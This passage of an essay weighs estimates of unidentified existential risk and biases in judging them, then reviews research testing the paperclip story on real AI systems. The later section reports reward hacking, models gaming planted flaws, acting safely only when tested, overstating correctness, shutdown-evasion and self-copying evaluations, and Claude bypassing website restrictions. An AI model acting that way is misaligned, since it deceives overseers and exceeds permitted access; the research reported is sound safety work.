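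Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this part of their argument is more speculative. They use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, which is only an assumption, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. The low limit for natural risks supports only the first step of the trend argument.

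### Only survivors can look back

Humanity's long survival might still reflect luck rather than safety because, as Bostrom objects, people could only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that dates its own fossils will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its history was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter. They assumed that after humans appeared, some further step, such as the development of language or writing, had to happen before anyone could do science. In their simplest model, this step has the same chance of happening every year. The correction is small, raising the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at most.

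Suppose the world is so dangerous that species typically go extinct within 1,000 years, while science normally takes a million years to develop. A few lucky species would still develop science before dying out, but nearly all of them would have done so unusually early, after about 1,000 years. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, which would be very surprising in such a world.

This reasoning fails if science always takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, because every species that gets that far will then see a survival record of at least that length, however great the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed schedule implausible. With an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 500 million. Anyone who believes humanity was that lucky should also allow some chance that science could have developed earlier, and it would take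 great confidence to put that chance even lower. They add that signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the timing doesn't look fixed.

Other species provide a check, because their extinction would have done little to prevent humans from studying them. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record suggests that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 550,000 chance of dying out in a given year. Both figures fit the limits. This check doesn't work for events that would destroy the whole planet, since they would leave no fossils. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to study those events. If such disasters were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but Earth formed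 fairly late. They concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

Selection also affects the short record of modern technology, because nobody would be around to count an invention that had destroyed humanity. Lesser disasters are better evidence because people survive to record them. No invention has yet caused a sudden catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. If inventions capable of killing everyone were common, some of these smaller catastrophes would probably have happened by now. This inference fails if the dangerous inventions were all like the bomb that might have ignited the atmosphere, which would have killed either everyone or only the people in its ordinary blast.

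## Estimates of unidentified risk, and how people judge what is left out

Hardly anyone has put a number on unidentified existential risk. Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed published estimates of existential risk in 2018 and found only one source with a figure for unknown risks, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. Toby Ord added another figure in *The Precipice* in 2020.

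### Two figures, 33 times apart

Ord judges that there is about a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen human-made risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His estimate excludes unforeseen natural hazards, which humanity's survival so far suggests pose little risk. Pamlin and Armstrong's judgement for "unknown consequences" over the same period is 0.1 per cent.

Ord could break his AI estimate into parts. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of people creating something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying these gives 10 per cent, and a sceptic can dispute either figure. With unforeseen risks there is no particular technology to ask about, so a sceptic can dispute only the final estimate.

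The two lists divide up the dangers differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Risk over 100 years | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| Stellar explosion | 0.0000001% | not listed |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | no figure |
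| Natural pandemic | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 0–10% |
| Other named human-made risks | 2% | 0.01% (nanotechnology only) |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 3.3% | 0.1% |

If Ord's risks are independent, multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives an 82.2 per cent chance of avoiding them all, so the total risk is 17.8 per cent. Leaving out the entry for unforeseen risks would give 15.0 per cent, which understates the total by about a sixth.

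Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or 16.7 per cent, which is close enough to 17.8 for numbers this rough. But subtracting the named risks from that total leaves about 2 per cent for the catch-all, instead of Ord's 3.3. Overall estimates of extinction risk, such as Leslie's 30 per cent, also imply a catch-all, but small changes in the estimates for named risks can easily be larger than the catch-all itself.

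Much of the 33-fold gap arises because Ord is generally more pessimistic. His estimate for nuclear war is 20 times Pamlin and Armstrong's, and his estimate for engineered pandemics is over 300 times theirs. The catch-all estimates are fairly close when each is compared with the same source's estimate for nuclear war. Ord's is 33 times as large, and Pamlin and Armstrong's is 20 times as large. The two sources agree most closely on asteroids, which astronomers can count.

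There is no obvious way to combine the two estimates. Their ordinary average is 1.7 per cent, but their geometric mean, which people often use for numbers that differ by large factors, is 0.6 per cent. Someone who thinks each figure equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average in an expected-utility calculation, and the higher figure largely determines that average. But even Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 per cent is as high as Ord's estimate for nuclear war, a risk few people would call negligible.

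### Objections to Ord's numbers

Ord warns that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For unforeseen risks, that gives a range of about 1.1 to 10 per cent. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is one eleventh of the lower end. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds Ord's caveat surprisingly confident and thinks that even someone who has studied the subject for a decade may not know the right order of magnitude for these numbers.

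A commenter replied that a factor of 3 is what "the right order of magnitude" means, because the halfway point between two powers of ten is a factor of about 3.2. This explains the caveat but does not show that it is wide enough.

Research on overconfidence gives some support to Aird's doubt. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure contains some quantity, the true value falls outside it 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did. If the ranges had been well judged and independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

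Aird was also surprised by how high the unforeseen entry was relative to the others, but had no argument for a different number, and it is hard to see what one would look like. The commenter who explained the factor of 3 also pointed out that there are too few of these events to check Ord's record, so at best someone could score his forecasts on other questions and hope the skill carries over. Agreement from later researchers might not help much either, because they may have started from Ord's table.

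Other critics dispute the estimates for the named risks. To reduce humanity to 7,000 people, an engineered pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of the population, and its makers would have to develop and spread it without being stopped. This is a good reason to doubt that a pandemic would cause extinction, but Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse, which might take fewer deaths. If the critics are right, the case for a large catch-all estimate is weaker too, because the argument that newer dangers are worse depends on the estimates for the named risks.

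### The car that won't start

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into possible causes, to estimate how often complex systems will fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete.

Researchers asked students to divide 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start among the causes shown in a diagram. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version with three of the named branches missing. They should have assigned more delays to "other" to cover the missing causes, and the researchers used the answers of people who saw the full diagram to calculate how many more.

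| Who judged, and what was missing | "Other" on the full diagram | What it should have become | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People assigned most of the probability of the omitted branches to the branches they could still see. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram judged it less likely that a car would fail to start. So an incomplete list can lower people's estimate of the total danger as well as the share they assign to "other".

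Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, were almost as insensitive to missing branches as the students. The mechanics' results seem a little better than that. With the same three branches missing, the students moved about 16 per cent of the missing probability to "other", while the mechanics moved about 41 per cent. Only 29 mechanics took part, so chance may explain some of the difference. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject still adjusted too little but did better than people who knew less.

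People may make this mistake because they don't think of causes that aren't in front of them, because they file a missing cause under one of the remaining headings, or because they trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They concluded that the failure to think of absent causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguous headings can make it worse.

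If trust explains the error, then the error is partly reasonable. When someone who has spent years on existential risks lists them, a reader has some grounds for thinking that the omissions are minor.

The experiment gives a reason to suspect that people who write lists assign too little probability to what they leave out, but it can't provide a correction for unidentified risks. The missing branches were familiar, and any driver would have recognised "ignition" when reminded of it. Nobody can give such a reminder about a danger that no one has conceived of. The students' figures were too low by factors of 3.3 and 2.7 and the mechanics' by 2.1, but these factors depend on how much the researchers removed. The "correct" answers are only those consistent with the other group's judgements, since nobody counted real breakdowns.

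Ord included the catch-all category of unidentified risks and gave it the same probability as engineered pandemics. Tripling his figure because students underestimated ignition faults would be a mistake.

### Why descriptions change probabilities

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general explanation. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If exactly one of two hypotheses A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

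P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning the strength of the person's evidence for it. A broad description tends to get less support than the combined support for its parts when they are judged separately. For example, "homicide" gets no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance" and "homicide by a stranger" combined, and usually less.

Suppose exactly one of four dangers will strike, and the evidence for each is equally strong. Someone judging the first danger should weigh 1 unit of support for it against 3 for the others, which gives a probability of 25 per cent. If they give "one of the others" only half the support it should have, they weigh 1 against 1.5 and get 40 per cent. Judging each danger this way gives four probabilities that add up to 160 per cent.

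People do make this error. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, told 115 people at Stanford that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. They named one course the student had taken and asked for the probability of each major separately. All but seven people gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Earlier studies had found totals above 100 per cent among physicians and options traders judging matters in their own fields.

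The totals were higher when the course was statistics or Western civilisation, which suited all four majors, than when it was French literature or physics. Koehler and colleagues suggest this happens because people with strong evidence for one hypothesis look less carefully at what the alternative includes. If the same happens with existential risks, a persuasive report on engineered pandemics could make readers neglect all other risks, even if its evidence, such as poor laboratory safety, also made unknown kinds of accidents more likely.

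If separate descriptions attract extra support, as support theory holds, giving ten dangers a line each may also inflate the total for the named risks. Ord's list could overestimate the named risks and still have too small a catch-all. The theory doesn't predict which error would be larger.

### Stories with too much detail

Detail can also make a single danger seem more likely than it is. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment in which some people estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. Others estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood, and they gave higher figures. The second event can't be more likely, because every flood that fits the second description also fits the first. The earthquake makes the story easier to believe because it supplies a cause, but it also makes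 the story less likely because the earthquake has to happen too.

By the same logic, a superintelligence that destroys humanity to make paperclips can't be more probable than one that destroys humanity for any reason, and neither can be more probable than human extinction from any cause. Someone who finds the paperclip story gripping and the broader categories dull may well judge the paperclip story more probable.

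Familiarity has a similar effect. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, Americans estimated that botulism killed 183 people a year, when it killed 2, and that diabetes killed about 1,500, when it killed nearly 39,000. Newspapers had a similar bias. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but two newspapers that the researchers checked ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases.

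Discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. Leaders of research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, came to regret raising the remote danger of contamination by new organisms, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity. A catch-all category contains no scenario to publicise, so discussing it may not have the same effect. However, people in these studies generally overestimated rare causes of death, so someone asked directly about unknown threats might also overestimate them.

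### When the argument itself is wrong

Very low estimates may be too low because the argument behind them may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) is the source of the earlier example, in which allowing for a flawed study raised one in a billion to about one in a million. Its formula averages the chance of disaster if the argument is sound and the chance if it is flawed, weighting each by how likely that case is. The correction matters most when the expert's figure is tiny, because almost any allowance for error will then be larger. It gives no general reason to raise a figure like Ord's 1 in 30, since a mistake there could go either way. His 1 in a billion for stellar explosions is much more likely to need raising, unless he had already allowed for mistakes.

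Retraction rates are one indication of how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. People also make mistakes in simple calculations, even when lives depend on them: hospital staff get drug doses wrong roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in each simple calculation is not unreasonable for risk estimates.

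An estimate can also be wrong because its model is wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth was losing heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat. He couldn't have found this error by checking his work, which makes it the closest of these examples to an unidentified risk.

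The safety record of nuclear power provides a rough check on very low estimates of risk. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, notes that safety analyses have sometimes claimed one failure per million years of reactor operation. The world's reactors had run for only about 15,000 years in total, and serious accidents had already happened. If the claimed rate applied to every reactor, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been about 1.5 per cent.

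### The collider safety reports

Physicists have applied this kind of reasoning to the risk that a particle collider could destroy the world. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the collisions might create strangelets, clumps of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter.

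Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The laboratory's review, led by Wit Busza, used this to set upper limits on the risk. Under its most cautious assumptions, the limit was about 1 in 10,000, which the first version described as "a comfortable margin of error".

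Adrian Kent, the physicist with the bet about quantum theory, objected. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Busza's group withdrew the description and refined the limit to about 1 in 100,000. With six billion people alive, that still meant up to 60,000 expected deaths. The other group's main limit, 1 in 50 million over ten years, meant up to 120. Kent doubts that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at the European laboratory CERN called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

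The multiplication is the ordinary expected-value calculation, and the panel leader didn't show what is wrong with it. But 120 is an upper limit, and Kent says the true risk may be zero. Physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent was criticizing people who treated the limits alone as reassuring.

He later suggested how Busza's group might have gone wrong. If disaster at the collider were almost certain, cosmic rays should have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be next to impossible. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon would be only one. The probability of getting none would then be

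e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

So the Moon's survival practically rules out a near-certain disaster, but it is weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

Kent's own published article mistakenly doubled the most cautious limit to 1 in 5,000, and he didn't correct it until 2015. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, also gives the doubled figure. The error doesn't affect the argument, but it shows how easily mistakes get into work meant to find them.

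The other group's argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere, far more than the risk the argument was meant to limit. The argument did have a gap, because nobody had allowed for observers existing only where their planet has survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original, and as far as anyone can tell the experiment was safe.

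Physicists at CERN did better with the Large Hadron Collider, where the main worry was microscopic black holes. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, with each later one covering some of the ways the previous one could fail. The black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and any dangerous ones produced by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will last, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

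Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) replies that a realistic upper limit on the risk has to include something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment is mistaken. That is a fair objection to the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure, but it doesn't settle what should replace it. With a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake, the total risk is 1 in 100,000 if a mistaken assessment means a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and 1 in 100 trillion if it means a 1 in a trillion chance. The calculation needs a probability of disaster for some reason the experts missed, which is another catch-all.

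Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 per cent is enough to raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

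### Measurements that may simply be wrong

Astronomers have a more systematic way to allow for unknown mistakes in measurements. In 1996 William Press tried to combine conflicting measurements of how fast the universe is expanding by giving each one some probability of being sound. In his method, a measurement counts normally if it is sound and is ignored if it is not.

With two measurements, both may be sound, or only the first, or only the second, or neither. Press's method calculates an answer for each of these four cases and averages the answers, giving more weight to the cases that fit the data better. If the measurements disagree, the cases where at least one is wrong get more weight, and the final answer becomes less certain. Researchers can also use a field's past failures to help set the starting probability that a measurement is sound.

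Hatfield made what he calls a minor change to Press's method. When a measurement is unsound, his version falls back on the researcher's prior beliefs instead of a very wide bell curve. He compared this with a 2018 method that assumes measurements are biased by an unknown amount instead of worthless. In three case studies, both methods roughly doubled the ordinary uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. Their results were usually within a factor of ten of each other.

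One case was the size of laser needed for nuclear fusion to release more energy than the laser delivers. For illustration, Hatfield assumed an estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take 1. The standard calculation gave a 90 per cent range of 9 to 12 megajoules. Press's method widened it to between 7 and 33, and the 2018 method to between 4 and 73. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California achieved the goal with about 2 megajoules, below all three ranges. This isn't a fair test of either method, because the starting estimate was invented, but it shows that even a generous allowance for surprises can be too small.

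These methods work best with several independent measurements of the same quantity, because disagreement between them can reveal a hidden error. The estimates of 1 in 30 and 0.1 per cent for unidentified risk can't be used this way, because both are opinions about a category whose contents nobody knows. Even if the two estimates matched, they could both be wrong.

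## Tests of the paperclip mechanism on real AI systems

Researchers have begun to test some of the paperclip story's assumptions on working AI systems. Most of these systems are language models, programs that write text and can operate other software if given access.

### How a proxy reward goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries something and receives a numerical score, called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward.

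Thorstad describes some failures in simple simulated worlds. One agent scored higher when it saw fewer dry tomato plants, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. The engineers had chosen a bad reward signal, as the owners do in the factory version of the paperclip story. Another agent learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This agent had learned a goal that only happened to fit its training, even though there was nothing wrong with the reward. That failure is closer to Yudkowsky's version of the story.

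### The goblins

A stranger example comes from ChatGPT, a much larger system. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the chatbot had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the chatbot's verbal habits and found that its use of the word "goblin" had risen 175 per cent since the launch.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a proxy reward. OpenAI had trained "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of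 ChatGPT.

Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language. But during training the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins. Engineers then used the model's own answers as examples for later training, and the model became more likely to mention goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also found excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

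The beginning of this case matches the paperclip mechanism. OpenAI wanted playfulness, accidentally rewarded something slightly different, and got a pointless behaviour that spread to situations where the reward had never applied. None of this required a clever AI. Gans's argument that a maximiser would restrain itself does not apply here, because it concerns an agent making strategic decisions, and the goblin behaviour spread without one.

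The goblin episode supports the idea that training can instil something arbitrary that nobody asked for, but not the further idea that the result will be an open-ended goal that the model plans to achieve. The model had a habit of saying "goblin", and there is no sign that it chose its answers in order to bring about more goblins. A goblin maximiser would have urged users to switch to the Nerdy personality and tried to stop engineers from filtering its training data. OpenAI filtered the data, withdrew the personality and removed the reward, and it reports no resistance.

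How the goblins were found is more worrying than the goblins themselves. Users and employees noticed the problem, which had not shown up as a falling test score. It helped that "goblin" is a funny word that anyone can search for. If the reward had slightly favoured overconfident answers instead, the habit might have spread just as far without anyone noticing.

### Loopholes in training

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on four games, each with a different deliberate flaw. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Some behaved safely only when a situation looked like a test, and some overstated the correctness of their answers. Others copied text to raise an automatic score or changed a score field that the researchers had left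 exposed.

In some cases the models' performance stayed the same or improved while the cheating became more common, so performance figures alone would not have revealed it. The tricks carried over to other situations to a limited extent, and they spread to other models trained on the first model's answers. Several tricks persisted more strongly when models learned them through reinforcement rather than imitation.

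The researchers planted the flaws, so the study can't show how common such flaws are in commercial training. The goblins show that at least one company had a flaw it didn't know about. Cheating at these games is also very different from planning to take over the Earth, because a model can learn to cheat by repeating whatever scored well before.

### Whether training produces convergent subgoals

The theorems about instrumental convergence describe ideal agents, so they don't show whether real training makes a model more inclined towards self-preservation or gathering resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for such a change in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released checkpoints (copies saved at many points during training).

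OLMo-3 first learned to imitate example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning came last, on problems whose answers a computer can check, in areas such as mathematics and programming. Alparslan and colleagues reasoned that convergent subgoals were most likely to appear in this stage, because only this stage trains the model directly against an objective.

They gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 tasks, which came from a 2025 benchmark for instrumental reasoning. The tasks cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted actions. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged how clearly each response showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. These are five of the 16 results:

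| Checkpoint | Responses counted, out of 76 | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The intervals for the first and last rows overlap slightly, but a task-by-task comparison is better because every checkpoint faced the same tasks. Thirteen tasks drew an instrumental response after imitation but not from the final model, and three changed in the other direction. If each change had been equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time, so the overall fall is probably real.

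The evidence for the peak is much weaker. Ten of the 16 extra responses had appeared before reinforcement learning began. The nearest checkpoints on either side of step 200 had rates of 34.2 and 38.2 per cent, and the highest of 16 noisy measurements is likely to be partly due to luck.

Disagreement between the judges adds more doubt. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same responses, and the two judges agreed on 68.75 per cent of them on average. At the peak they agreed on only 55.3 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both had tossed coins. Agreement rose to 88.2 per cent for the final model, but two judges who each flagged 12 per cent of the responses at random would have agreed on 79 per cent, because both would have answered "no" to most of them.

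In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the figure also fell, from 35.5 per cent after imitation to 22.4 per cent at the end of training. Alparslan and colleagues did not test this model's intermediate checkpoints.

Even a correctly judged response would not prove that the model has a goal. One prompt puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and asks for its plans, including steps that "humans may not immediately notice". A model might write something devious because the prompt encourages it, or because its training data contains many stories about devious machines. The scenario is hypothetical, and the model might answer differently in another context. The rate may also have fallen because the model became less inclined to scheme, or only because it became less likely to write the scheme down. Alparslan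 and colleagues say that researchers would have to look inside the model to find out.

The study is evidence against the simplest prediction, that more reinforcement learning means more power-seeking. But it is a weak test of instrumental convergence, which is about capable agents pursuing goals in the world. A model trained on mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, has little to gain from gathering resources.

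A system's actions are usually better evidence than its written answers to a leading question. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in October the AI company Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by Claude, including submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on real websites. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) adds that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

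### Whether an AI keeps its goal

The paperclip maximiser resists any change to its goal, whereas language models have often drifted away from theirs. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift over more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

Each model managed a simulated investment fund and had a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The simulation made this goal conflict with profit. News articles and emails from stakeholders then pushed the model towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. In a harder version, the model had to make profits first, as a temporary step towards cutting emissions, and then notice when to change back. A drift score of 0 meant the model did as well as in an undisturbed run, and the maximum score was 1.

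Models told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 under pressure when the instructions simply stated the goal. Drift was much lower when the instructions also called it the "one and only goal" and told the model to ignore the other one.

In the harder version, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better, and its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. Arike and colleagues describe its adherence as nearly perfect, but that is too generous for the hardest case, which combined pressure with 64 steps of the temporary goal. In that case, it bought the right stocks but kept many of the old ones it should have sold, scoring 0.72 for drift through inaction.

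Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the model's history with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone was not the cause. When they replaced only the model's own earlier replies with random strings, models became more likely to go wrong as the number of strings grew. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. A temporary goal that becomes permanent is one way an AI could end up valuing money or power for its own sake, but the drift in this experiment looks more like the models repeating past behaviour than valuing the temporary goal.

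Newer models are less prone to goal drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift over 30 steps. However, several of them drifted when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

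These experiments don't test whether an AI would defend a goal that training had built into it, because the goals came from written instructions. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when the messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which are qualities companies train for. Some of the drift may therefore have come from the models following goals they had learned in training. Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital simulation in which the instructions told the AI to put insured patients first, while the pressure pushed it to treat the sickest first. A high drift score is not always bad, since many people would prefer an agent that drifted in that simulation.

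### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

In the paperclip story, the maximiser never gets distracted. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this assumes a "supercoherent" AI as well as a superintelligent one. Humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, but their behaviour is often inconsistent and self-defeating.

He and several colleagues later looked for the same thing in AI systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into two parts:

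Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but its average is correct, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. In a blog post about the paper, they treat the paperclip maximiser as the classic case of bias, because it consistently pursues the wrong thing.

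Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its errors came from variance, as a share of the total. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result too. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, and this effect would come from the questions, whichever model was answering them.

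The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to move there reliably.

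In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM objected to the whole measure. Under it, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments, the researchers agreed that they had overstated some of the implications, and they revised their blog post. One of them still thought the nearly perfect model would be reassuring, because its rare misbehaviour would not add up to a consistent plan.

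That reassurance seems too strong to me, because the measure compares separate attempts at a task, and a single attempt could cause a catastrophe. If an AI relentlessly pursued paperclips in one run and staples in the next, its errors would vary widely between runs and count as incoherent, but either run could end in disaster. A better test would measure whether an AI's mistakes within a single long run all served the same goal.

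Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had well-chosen targets. If the training objective were wrong, they expect that error to dominate as models became more capable, since a better model would get closer to the wrong target. Their findings are therefore some evidence against the version of the paperclip story in which a model steadily pursues an accidental goal, but not against the factory version, in which people choose a bad goal and the AI learns it well.

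### Understanding a goal and having it

Perhaps an AI that understands language would never take such a goal literally. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad accepts that this could happen if engineers had to write the goal as a simple formula. But he cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models have a good grasp of morality and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded request.

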